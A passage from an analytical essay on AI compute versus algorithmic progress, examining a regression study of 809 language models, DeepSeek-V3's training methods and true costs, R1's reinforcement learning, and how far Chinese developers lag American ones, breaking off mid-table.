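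Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, makes this case in his essay for Epoch AI. He guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of historical gains, and concludes that having a lot of compute is a significant advantage in research as well as in training. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress might accelerate, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that algorithms have kept improving at the same pace even though runs at frontier scale have become rarer.

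Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. A large laboratory's small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of high-end chips, far more than an independent researcher can get. This seems right, but if a few hundred chips are enough to recognise a major idea, then a well-funded start-up can find one, even if a hobbyist can't. A scale-dependent idea can also be clearly useful at small scale. The transformer showed a 7.9-fold gain in models that ran on a handful of old chips.

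### What 809 models show

Experiments like these isolate one method at a time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) instead compares 809 finished language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, to estimate how much of the difference in their scores came from compute and how much from better methods.

Their measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They convert each score into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. The regression then treats a model's log-odds as a sum:

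log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that spread to everyone. The developer effect captures what one company does consistently better than others, and the remainder is specific to the model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which would raise a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

The period effect, which measures shared progress, rose by 0.69 between the first and last periods. For a typical model, that was equivalent to about 7.5 times the compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). The largest developer effects, for Nvidia and Microsoft, were equivalent to about 61 times the compute, relative to a group of small developers. Among models from the same company, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

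At the frontier, compute mattered more than all of this. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for which Mertens and colleagues use a compute figure about 5,000 times as large. Compute accounts for 77 percent of the first model's score and 88 percent of the second's, which the researchers summarise as 80 to 90 percent. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only about a third of the variation in scores.

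Methods mattered most for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15 percent fell 50-fold, with company-specific methods and shared progress contributing about equally. This is the access effect described earlier, in which old capabilities come to require less compute.

The challenger in the worked example needed an efficiency advantage of 20 times, so 61 times would be more than enough. But Nvidia and Microsoft, two of the richest companies in the world, have that advantage over small developers. All ten major developers had positive estimates. In this sample, good methods and large resources mostly went together.

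### What the regression cannot show

That pattern also makes the results hard to interpret, because compute was not assigned to developers at random. A company with excellent engineers attracts money and buys more compute, so some of the apparent effect of compute may be the effect of the engineers.

The compute figures are estimates too. Mertens and colleagues use the formula C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens comes to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. This goes wrong in several ways:

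- OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.5, so the figure comes from a website, LifeArchitect.ai, that estimates such things. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute to the improvement over Llama 2 would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 in log-odds.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters are idle for any given token. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 appears to count all 671 billion, which would overstate its compute and make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. Its estimated advantage over small developers is only 2.3 times.
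- A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The formula counts the small model's training and ignores the teacher's. Part of the 61-fold advantage may therefore be somebody's compute under another name.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures, and compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier. However, the listed contributions add up to 1.2 while the stated total is 2.5, which weakens this check.

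The developer effects are least certain for the companies at the frontier, where they would matter most. The estimated advantage for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is roughly 9 to 13 times, but the margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be zero. The regression therefore doesn't establish whether these companies had important secrets.

The study by Mertens and colleagues is also weak evidence on whether better methods help more at larger scale. Its main analysis assumes that a better method multiplies everybody's compute equally. When they relaxed that assumption, the effect of compute did seem to grow over time, but by too little to distinguish from chance. That doesn't contradict the LSTM experiments, since nearly every model in the sample was already a transformer. When they looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute added just 0.47.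 The same conversion then gives shared progress of about 50 times for those models, instead of 7.5. With so few models, neither figure deserves much confidence, but the split between compute and methods clearly depends on which models are included.

A second test, on difficult mathematics problems, gave similar results, with compute accounting for about three-quarters of the best scores. Both analyses leave out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, and the data end in March 2025. The results cover a period when developers improved their models mainly by making training runs larger, and they may not hold for methods that have become important since.

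### Whether modest models catch up

Gundlach also led the work on "meek" models described earlier, in which a developer who spends a fixed $1,000 on each training run eventually converges on the frontier.

The argument depends on the assumptions that both developers learn to predict the same fixed body of human text and that error follows the same scaling law for both. It also depends on the assumption that hardware improves by 1.4 times a year and algorithms by 2.8 times, with the small developer getting the full benefit of each. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that the frontier developer's spending grows by about 3.6 times a year, though they find that a slowdown after five years would change little.

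Under those assumptions the gap in error is largest after

t = ln(ln F / ln M) / (b × (ln F − ln M)) years,

where F and M are the yearly growth factors of the frontier and meek developers' effective compute. With F = 14, M = 3.9 and b = 0.155, this gives 3.3 years.

The assumption about algorithms conflicts with the LSTM experiments. If much of the progress is scale-dependent, a developer on a fixed budget gains less than the assumed 2.8 times a year. If it gains 1.3 times a year, the rate implied for very small runs, M falls to about 1.8, and the gap peaks after 4.7 years instead of 3.3 and is about twice as large at its peak. The gap then closes slowly, with the meek developer's removable error halving every 7.5 years instead of every 3.3. A rate of 1.3 is an extreme case, since $1,000 buys much more than 10^16 FLOP, but it shows how much the timing depends on this assumption.

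Fogelson and colleagues treat scale-dependent progress as if the frontier developer's compute grew faster, so their result for measures with an upper limit still holds. But that result concerns the distant future. They say the gap can widen for a considerable time first, and a lead that lasts only a few years could still be decisive.

A serious challenger would also increase its spending over time, unlike the meek developer with its fixed $1,000. If the challenger's compute stays at a twentieth of the incumbent's as both grow, the incumbent's removable error is always about 37 percent lower, given the same exponent. The absolute difference shrinks from the start, because both errors are shrinking. On this measure, the challenger would do much better than the meek developer.

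Convergence is fastest for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of the model people can run on a fixed budget per word grows ninefold each year. A model ten times larger normally takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so users get access to systems they could never have built. But someone else must train those systems first, so this spreads the use of AI more than the ability to lead in it.

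The hardest assumption to defend is that a small difference in error means a small difference in ability. Very little of what people write involves arithmetic, so learning it barely improves a model's average prediction, but it lets the model do something its rival can't. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the problem is worst in contests, where each side looks for situations the other hasn't mastered.

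## DeepSeek-V3 and what its efficiency bought

The best-known apparent counterexample to the complementarity argument is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains in detail how the company trained it. The model scored about as well on many tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models, and DeepSeek put its training cost at $5.6 million. If a challenger can match the leaders for that price, better methods can substitute for compute, and the incumbents' chips protect them much less than the argument assumes.

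### How V3 saves resources

The largest saving in arithmetic comes from mixture of experts. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. In all but the first three of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward part with 257 smaller networks, called experts. One of these processes every token. The layer scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, picks the 8 with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

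DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, for each token. Training compute depends on the parameters in use, so the model takes far less compute to train than a dense model of the same total size. It still needs as much memory, because the chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

The experts sit on different chips, so the work has to be spread evenly. If a few experts get most of the tokens, their chips hold up all the others, and the neglected experts learn little. Developers usually deal with this by adding a penalty for uneven loads to the error that training minimises, but the model then gives up some accuracy to keep the loads even. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, b, which counts only when the layer picks experts:

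pick the 8 experts with the highest s + b,

where s is the expert's score for the token. After each training step, b falls by 0.001 if the expert had too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it had too few. The weight of the expert's output still depends on s alone.

In a test on models with a billion parameters, the error was 2.253 with the bonus, 2.253 with a penalty applied to whole batches of text, and 2.258 with a penalty applied to each sequence. So the benefit seems to come from letting the loads vary between texts, and the bonus is only one way to do that.

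Multi-head latent attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. When a model writes text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them for each new one. In a long conversation these take up a lot of memory. V3 has 128 attention heads, and a standard design would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which it can work out the keys and values, and another 64 that help encode the token's position. The total is 576, about one fifty-seventh as many.

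DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory, and the chips can in theory multiply them twice as fast, but they cover only a narrow range of values. The standard remedy is to rescale a whole table of numbers until the largest one fits, which can push the small ones towards zero if the table contains one very large value. DeepSeek rescaled small groups separately (128 numbers at a time for the signals passing through the network, blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters), so an extreme value affects only its own group.

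Another problem was that the chips add up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, which produced errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. DeepSeek's engineers therefore moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trial runs on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

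Multi-token prediction is a way for a model to learn more from the same text. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. During training, V3 had an extra module that also predicted the token after that. DeepSeek could remove the module afterwards without harming the finished model, or use its predictions to generate text faster. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, multi-token prediction raised the score on a set of programming problems from 44.5 to 53.7 percent. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.5 to 66.6, and the model's ability to predict text hardly changed.

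The remaining method dealt with the connections between chips. American export rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links. Mixture of experts needs a lot of communication, since each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. On DeepSeek's cluster, communication took about as long as computation, so chips that did one and then the other would have computed only about half the time.

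DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, breaks the work into pieces and interleaves them, so that the data for one batch travels while the chips compute on another. The engineers also limited each token to four machines of eight chips each, because the links between machines were only about a third as fast as those inside them. They also wrote their own low-level communication code. Even with the overlap, moving data occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip, or about 15 percent.

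Most of this built on published work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google had used mixture of experts for translation in 2020, that the French company Mistral had released a language model that used it, and that DeepSeek had described its own version in January 2024. DeepSeek had already used latent attention in its previous model, V2. The technical report credits an earlier paper by other researchers with inspiring multi-token prediction. V3 combined many moderate improvements, which is closer to Hanson's picture of progress than to Yudkowsky's.

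### The bill, and the comparison with Llama

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster. The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours, a little under two months. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and training it to follow instructions took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

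Commentators often compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta had released five months earlier. The formula from the previous section, C = 6 × N × D, gives the training compute of both, where N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens:

- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

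Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters, as Mertens and colleagues appear to have done, would give a figure 18 times too high.

The test scores below come from DeepSeek's own evaluation of both models before any training to follow instructions. MMLU-Pro is the harder version of MMLU, and MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
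| Chip-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million |
| Error in predicting text (bits per byte) | 0.548 | 0.542 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| MATH | 61.6 | 49.0 |

Llama took about 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and about 11 times as many chip-hours. The two ratios agree because the chips worked at nearly the same rate, about 340 trillion operations a second each by this rough formula. Almost all of the difference in compute comes from the number of parameters in use, which was 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The 8-bit arithmetic and the overlapping let DeepSeek's chips keep up with Meta's less restricted ones, despite slow links and a design that needs a lot of communication, but they didn't reduce the number of operations.

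A compute-equivalent gain compares an old and a new method on the same task with everything else held constant. Almost nothing was held constant here, so the elevenfold difference should not be read as an algorithmic gain of that size. DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and programming in its training data, which would help on the tests where V3 is furthest ahead. Llama is still slightly better at predicting text. V3 also came out five months later, which is worth a factor of about 1.6 at a threefold improvement a year.

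Llama was also an easy model to beat. In DeepSeek's tests, Qwen2.5 72B, a dense 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat Llama on both MMLU-Pro and MATH, scoring 58.3 and 54.4. If Alibaba used about as much text as the others did, training Qwen took roughly a sixth of Llama's compute and twice V3's. That would mean a developer could save most of the compute without mixture of experts. V3 scores higher than Qwen, and the remaining twofold saving fits Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that mixture of experts at most doubles training efficiency.

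### What the headline cost left out

In its technical report, DeepSeek excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data from the $5.6 million cost of V3. The figure is best understood as the cost of repeating the final training run with the code, data and right settings already in hand. It is therefore a good guide to what an incumbent would spend to copy V3, but a poor guide to what a challenger would need to invent it.

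The technical report describes some of the missing experiments, which gives a minimum for their cost. To test multi-token prediction and load balancing, DeepSeek trained four models with 2.4 billion parameters in use, on 1.33 trillion tokens each, and four with 20.9 billion, on 540 or 578 billion tokens. By the same formula, these eight runs took 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 11 percent of V3's training compute. The trial runs for 8-bit arithmetic were of similar size and may have added another 8 or 9 percent. All these runs together would cost about a million dollars at DeepSeek's prices, and they include only tests of methods that worked. V3 also learned from the answers of an early version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, and the 5,000 hours for instruction training don't seem to include training that model.

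DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described how its staff worked in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates into English. Latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, and a team then spent months getting it to work. Anyone at the company could use the training cluster at any time without approval, so DeepSeek must have had chips to spare.

Those chips came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang had founded before DeepSeek and that funded it. According to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an earlier interview with Liang, the fund had spent about 200 million yuan on a cluster of 1,100 chips and then 1 billion yuan (around $150 million) on about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. ChinaTalk's introduction to the later interview gives High-Flyer's last valuation as $8 billion. DeepSeek was a small company, but it had far more resources than a basement project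 could expect.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it had when it trained V3. The most widely repeated figure, published by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, is 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, repeated the figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) but warned that it might not be true. He was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports. He guessed that the largest American developers had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and estimated that 50,000 would cost about $1 billion, or about $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips used for V3 would cost $41 million, seven times the headline figure, though DeepSeek could reuse them for other models.

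Later evidence makes 50,000 look too high. In July 2026 the Chinese news service Yicai saw minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, though neither he nor the company has confirmed them. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek had computing resources equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. If so, it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before that. The two figures are easier to reconcile if many of the 50,000 were H20s, which are much weaker for training, or if some belonged to High-Flyer. A founder asking investors for money to buy chips also has a reason to understate how many he has. The firmest numbers are still the 2,048 chips in the technical report and the 10,000 older A100s that the company acknowledged.

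These estimates also limit how large a share of DeepSeek's compute the final run can have taken:

| Chips available | Final run as a share of one year's chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| 2,048 (only the cluster in the technical report) | 16 percent |
| 10,000 | 3 percent |
| 50,000 | 0.6 percent |

DeepSeek used some of its remaining capacity to serve customers, and some chips were probably idle, so the V3 run's share of research compute would be higher than these figures. But even if DeepSeek had owned only the training cluster, the run would have occupied it for less than two months of the year. Amodei gives no share for American developers, but says that they too have many more chips than they need to train their headline models. They use the rest to develop ideas, and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready for release or take more than one attempt.

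A challenger therefore needs enough compute to find out which combination of methods works, as well as enough for one successful training run, which is all the $5.6 million covers.

### A broken barrier, or the normal trend

Many people concluded in January 2025 that DeepSeek had overcome the resource barrier. Fortune (2025) reported that its latest model was said to equal or surpass the leading American ones "at a fraction of the cost", and that its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Part of this view persists in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), which describes V3's successor as proof that Chinese companies could compete with Silicon Valley's best despite the export restrictions.

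Meta had far more compute than DeepSeek and used 11 times as much on one model, yet that model did worse on most of DeepSeek's tests. This result counts against the view that the developer with the most chips always has the best model. It is consistent with the complementarity argument, under which a developer with enough compute and a better method can beat one with more compute for a while.

The claim that V3 matched the leading models is less certain. In DeepSeek's own tests, after instruction training, V3 scored 90.2 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 78.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74.6 for GPT-4o. It trailed Claude by 42.0 percent to 50.8 on a test of fixing faults in real software, and GPT-4o by 24.9 to 38.2 on short factual questions. OpenAI had also released a preview of a newer rival, its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In its technical report,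 DeepSeek claims the best mathematics results only among models that don't reason at length.

Amodei argued that V3's low cost was roughly what people should have expected. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, so an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper by the end of 2024. He thought V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet and counted this as another factor of two, so on the normal trend a model of V3's quality would cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

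V3's $5.6 million is an eighth of Sonnet's cost if Sonnet cost $45 million, so V3 was ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than that and behind it if Sonnet cost less. Amodei wouldn't give the exact figure, but he concluded that V3 was on trend at best. That conclusion depends heavily on his guesses. With the threefold yearly improvement from the worked example, the threshold falls to between $25 million and $33 million, and "a few" tens of millions could easily be more than that. V3 was probably close to the trend, but his numbers aren't precise enough to show whether it was slightly ahead.

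Amodei also had an interest in playing down a competitor. But he concedes, against his own industry's interest, that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs, a trend that the leading developers normally set. In his summary, DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. By that measure, its efficiency brought it close to the leaders but not ahead of them.

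### Whether the leaders could use the methods too

Amodei expected American and Chinese developers to adopt any of DeepSeek's methods they hadn't already found and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars. Like Epoch AI, he expected better methods to increase total spending. He described most improvements in methods as small, multiplying efficiency by about 1.2, while some double it and a rare few increase it tenfold.

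DeepSeek made copying easy by publishing its methods and the trained parameters. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours were enough for 11 runs like V3's, or for one run with 11 times the compute. If Meta had adopted DeepSeek's methods, it would have erased DeepSeek's advantage in method and still had more compute. Some of the methods were specific to DeepSeek's cluster, because its engineers had tuned the communication code to it, but a company with better links between its chips would have needed less of that code.

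It is harder to show that the leaders did adopt the methods, because they now publish little about their own designs. There are a few signs that the ideas spread. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the training setup from DeepSeek's V2 paper to his own models, according to ChinaTalk's translation. Before V3 came out, Nvidia had announced that its next generation of chips would support a form of the fine-grained rescaling that DeepSeek had to build in software. This fits Amodei's prediction that American companies would get the same savings mainly through their own work.

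Liang's account in 2024 also suggests that some of V3's efficiency came from catching up with the world's best developers. He estimated that China's best developers needed twice as much compute as the world's best because of weaker architectures and training methods, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. DeepSeek was trying to close this fourfold gap. He called V2 quite ordinary by the standards of American innovation, and thought it had surprised Silicon Valley mainly because it came from China.

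He didn't expect secrecy to protect anyone for long, either. He said that even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up, although copying takes time and money. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which would produce the next idea.

### Chips or money

In the same interview, Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds. He said money had "never been the problem" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Amodei, however, thought DeepSeek was not much more constrained by chips than American companies were, and that the export controls were not the main reason for its innovations.

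The technical report partly supports Liang on this point. DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and hand-wrote its communication code because the links were slow, and the report includes requests to chip makers for hardware that would make such workarounds unnecessary. The export rules clearly influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But mixture of experts, latent attention and multi-token prediction would save resources on any chip, so Amodei may be right that most of the innovation would have happened anyway.

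Liang's claim about money stayed true for less than two years. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in The Information that DeepSeek relied entirely on his personal wealth until about April 2026. According to their article's headline, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the company to raise funds. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, of which Zhang says 20 billion yuan came from Liang. Within weeks DeepSeek was negotiating a second round, partly to pay for more computing capacity, but Liang suspended the talks in July. Fan and Li attribute the suspension partly to his annoyance that the minutes of the investor meeting had leaked.

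If those minutes are genuine, Liang now attributes every gap between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing power. He lists the export controls and lower investment as causes. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has about a twentieth of the compute of the leading American companies, the same ratio as in the worked example. If that is right, Amodei's estimate of a gap of two or three times no longer holds. He had expected the export controls to widen the gap with the next generation of clusters.

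Chips are still scarce, and money can't completely fix that. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the minutes, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". According to the minutes, Huawei's limited production is a bigger constraint than its technology.

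Data has become expensive as well. Momentum Works, which published translated extracts from an unofficial transcript of the meeting, quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek can't afford as much high-quality annotation as American companies, and that half of its core researchers now spend their time labelling data. He later says that the real bottleneck for annotation is time, and that more money wouldn't speed it up. Each claim may be true of a different kind of data. Either way, a company famous for its algorithms was also short of labelled data, which its American rivals had started collecting earlier.

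Liang still claims an advantage in efficiency. He told the investors that American developers take costs less seriously because they don't have to, and so never learn to reduce them. If he is right, the leaders have been slower to adopt cheap methods than Amodei predicted, and a challenger can keep some advantage even after publishing everything. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from an unverified transcript of a sales pitch, but companies that can solve most problems by buying more chips probably would pay less attention to efficiency.

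That advantage isn't enough for DeepSeek to train the largest models. According to Zhang, Liang said that the largest use about 800 billion parameters on each token, more than 20 times as many as V3, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new money on compute.

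## Chinese developers from R1 to late 2026: did the gap close?

Several Chinese developers besides DeepSeek now have good methods but too few chips: Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which makes GLM; and the internet company Alibaba, which makes Qwen. American export controls limit the chips they can all buy. None of these companies has clearly overtaken the American leaders, at least in general-purpose language models. If better methods could fully make up for missing compute, at least one of them should have by now. Most estimates put the best of them three to ten months behind, and they were probably closest in January 2025.

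### R1 and the speed of imitation

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, but it didn't publish the procedure. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, and published both the method and the trained parameters.

*How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 tests, puts the delay at 4.3 months, because R1 passed several scores that o1-preview had passed first. The previous big step took much longer to copy. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that Meta's Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a set of unusual programming tasks.

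Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe R1's training in *Nature*, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started from V3 as it was before any training to follow instructions, and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, such as 16. Each attempt earned a reward r, mainly for a correct answer, and the training procedure compared it with the rest of its group:

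advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, then repeats this with new problems. Many other versions of reinforcement learning need a second large model to estimate how good each attempt is. DeepSeek saved that compute by using the group average instead.

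This training alone raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek then added written examples and further rounds of training to make the reasoning readable, and released the result as R1.

According to the *Nature* paper, the reasoning stage cost $294,000. At DeepSeek's usual price of $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or about a twentieth of V3's final run. The $294,000 excludes the cost of earlier experiments, as V3's headline cost does, and the cost of training V3 itself. A team without a base model as good as V3 could not have made R1 for that amount.

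So the idea spread quickly to DeepSeek, which already had most of what it needed. It had described the training procedure in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. R1 was therefore partly an imitation and partly DeepSeek's own work. Amodei argued at the time that several developers could make good reasoning models for a while because developers had so far spent little on this kind of training, and that this would end once the leaders spent more. OpenAI had already announced its next reasoning model, o3, a month before R1 came out.

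DeepSeek then used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked answers and trained much smaller existing Qwen and Llama models on them. After this distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME, while a model of the same size reached only 47.0 percent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. A small developer could get better results by training on a strong model's answers than by repeating the reinforcement learning itself.

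American officials and companies suspected that DeepSeek had done the same to them. OpenAI said it knew of groups in China trying to copy American models through distillation and was reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks compared the practice to carmakers buying and examining one another's engines. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denies deliberately training V3 on other models' answers, but says its web training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

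### After R1

DeepSeek took much longer with its next large model. By June 2025 the company had put R2, the planned successor to R1, on hold. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* relays a report that Nvidia chips had become scarce in China and that Liang was unhappy with R2's performance. Two months later, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had failed to train the model on Huawei chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use.

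DeepSeek kept improving its existing models. An update to R1 in May 2025 brought it level with the best American models again, according to The Decoder, and V3.2 followed in December. In its paper on V3.2, DeepSeek admits that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models. It attributes this to using less training compute, and plans to use more. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a quarter more than V3 a year earlier. By comparison, both developers in the worked example above multiplied their compute by five each year.

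DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation, V4, on 24 April 2026. Mint had reported in January that DeepSeek found the results from Huawei and other Chinese chips unacceptable and turned to Nvidia's for some of the training. In February an American official told Reuters that the company had used Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most powerful, which it was not allowed to import. The official wouldn't explain how DeepSeek had obtained them, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. DeepSeek did not respond to either report.

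DeepSeek had advertised the low cost of V3, but its paper on V4 gives no training cost. Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek's new model has been met with a shrug* infers that V4 was not cheap, partly because 16 months had passed since V3. The delay is weak evidence, since failed runs on Huawei chips would also explain it. But those runs would have cost money too, and DeepSeek had good reason to publish V4's cost if it was low.

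Other Chinese developers released strong models that summer, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max about two weeks later. According to Business Standard, Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or exceed Fable 5, one of Anthropic's best models, on public tests, and K3 performed about as well as the most expensive American models. The analyst Poe Zhao said that R1 had looked exceptional, while the new releases suggested that China now had a repeatable way to get close to the frontier.

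K3 looked less impressive in government testing. The British and American AI institutes tested it together on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser to measure how far a model can get towards a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. The American institute, CAISI, warns that its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is uncertain because it rests on this one test.

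The new models were more useful than R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, can do many of the programming tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. The new models were also cheap to run. According to Business Standard, one complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Fable 5.

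However, K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, at least three times as many as V3, although they use only some of them at a time. As we would expect from the complementarity argument, Moonshot and Alibaba used their methods to build bigger models, which need more chips.

Video generation is an exception to the general pattern. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took the lead with its Seedance model. This supports Hanson's view that firms can get ahead in narrow areas, but it isn't a case of a poor developer beating a rich one. OpenAI had shelved its own video tool because of the cost, and ByteDance is a rich company that sold its service at a very large discount.

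### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure the lag as a length of time. If a closed model first scores 50 percent on a test in January and an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download) does so in June, the lag is five months. Estimates of the lag for open-weight models are a fair guide to the lag for Chinese ones. *How far behind are open models* repeated its analysis with only Chinese models and found almost the same result for every date since mid-2024.

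Epoch AI measures the lag on its *Open-weight models* page with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. The index has a separate version for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag from outside data in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, then ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, on several kinds of task. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a published index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, and The Straits Times reported the result in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The most recent figure comes from inside DeepSeek. The Information reported it first, followed by the Korean broadcaster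 SBS in *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*.

| Date | Source | Measure | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general index | 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI | Open-weight models, outside data | 4 to 8 months |
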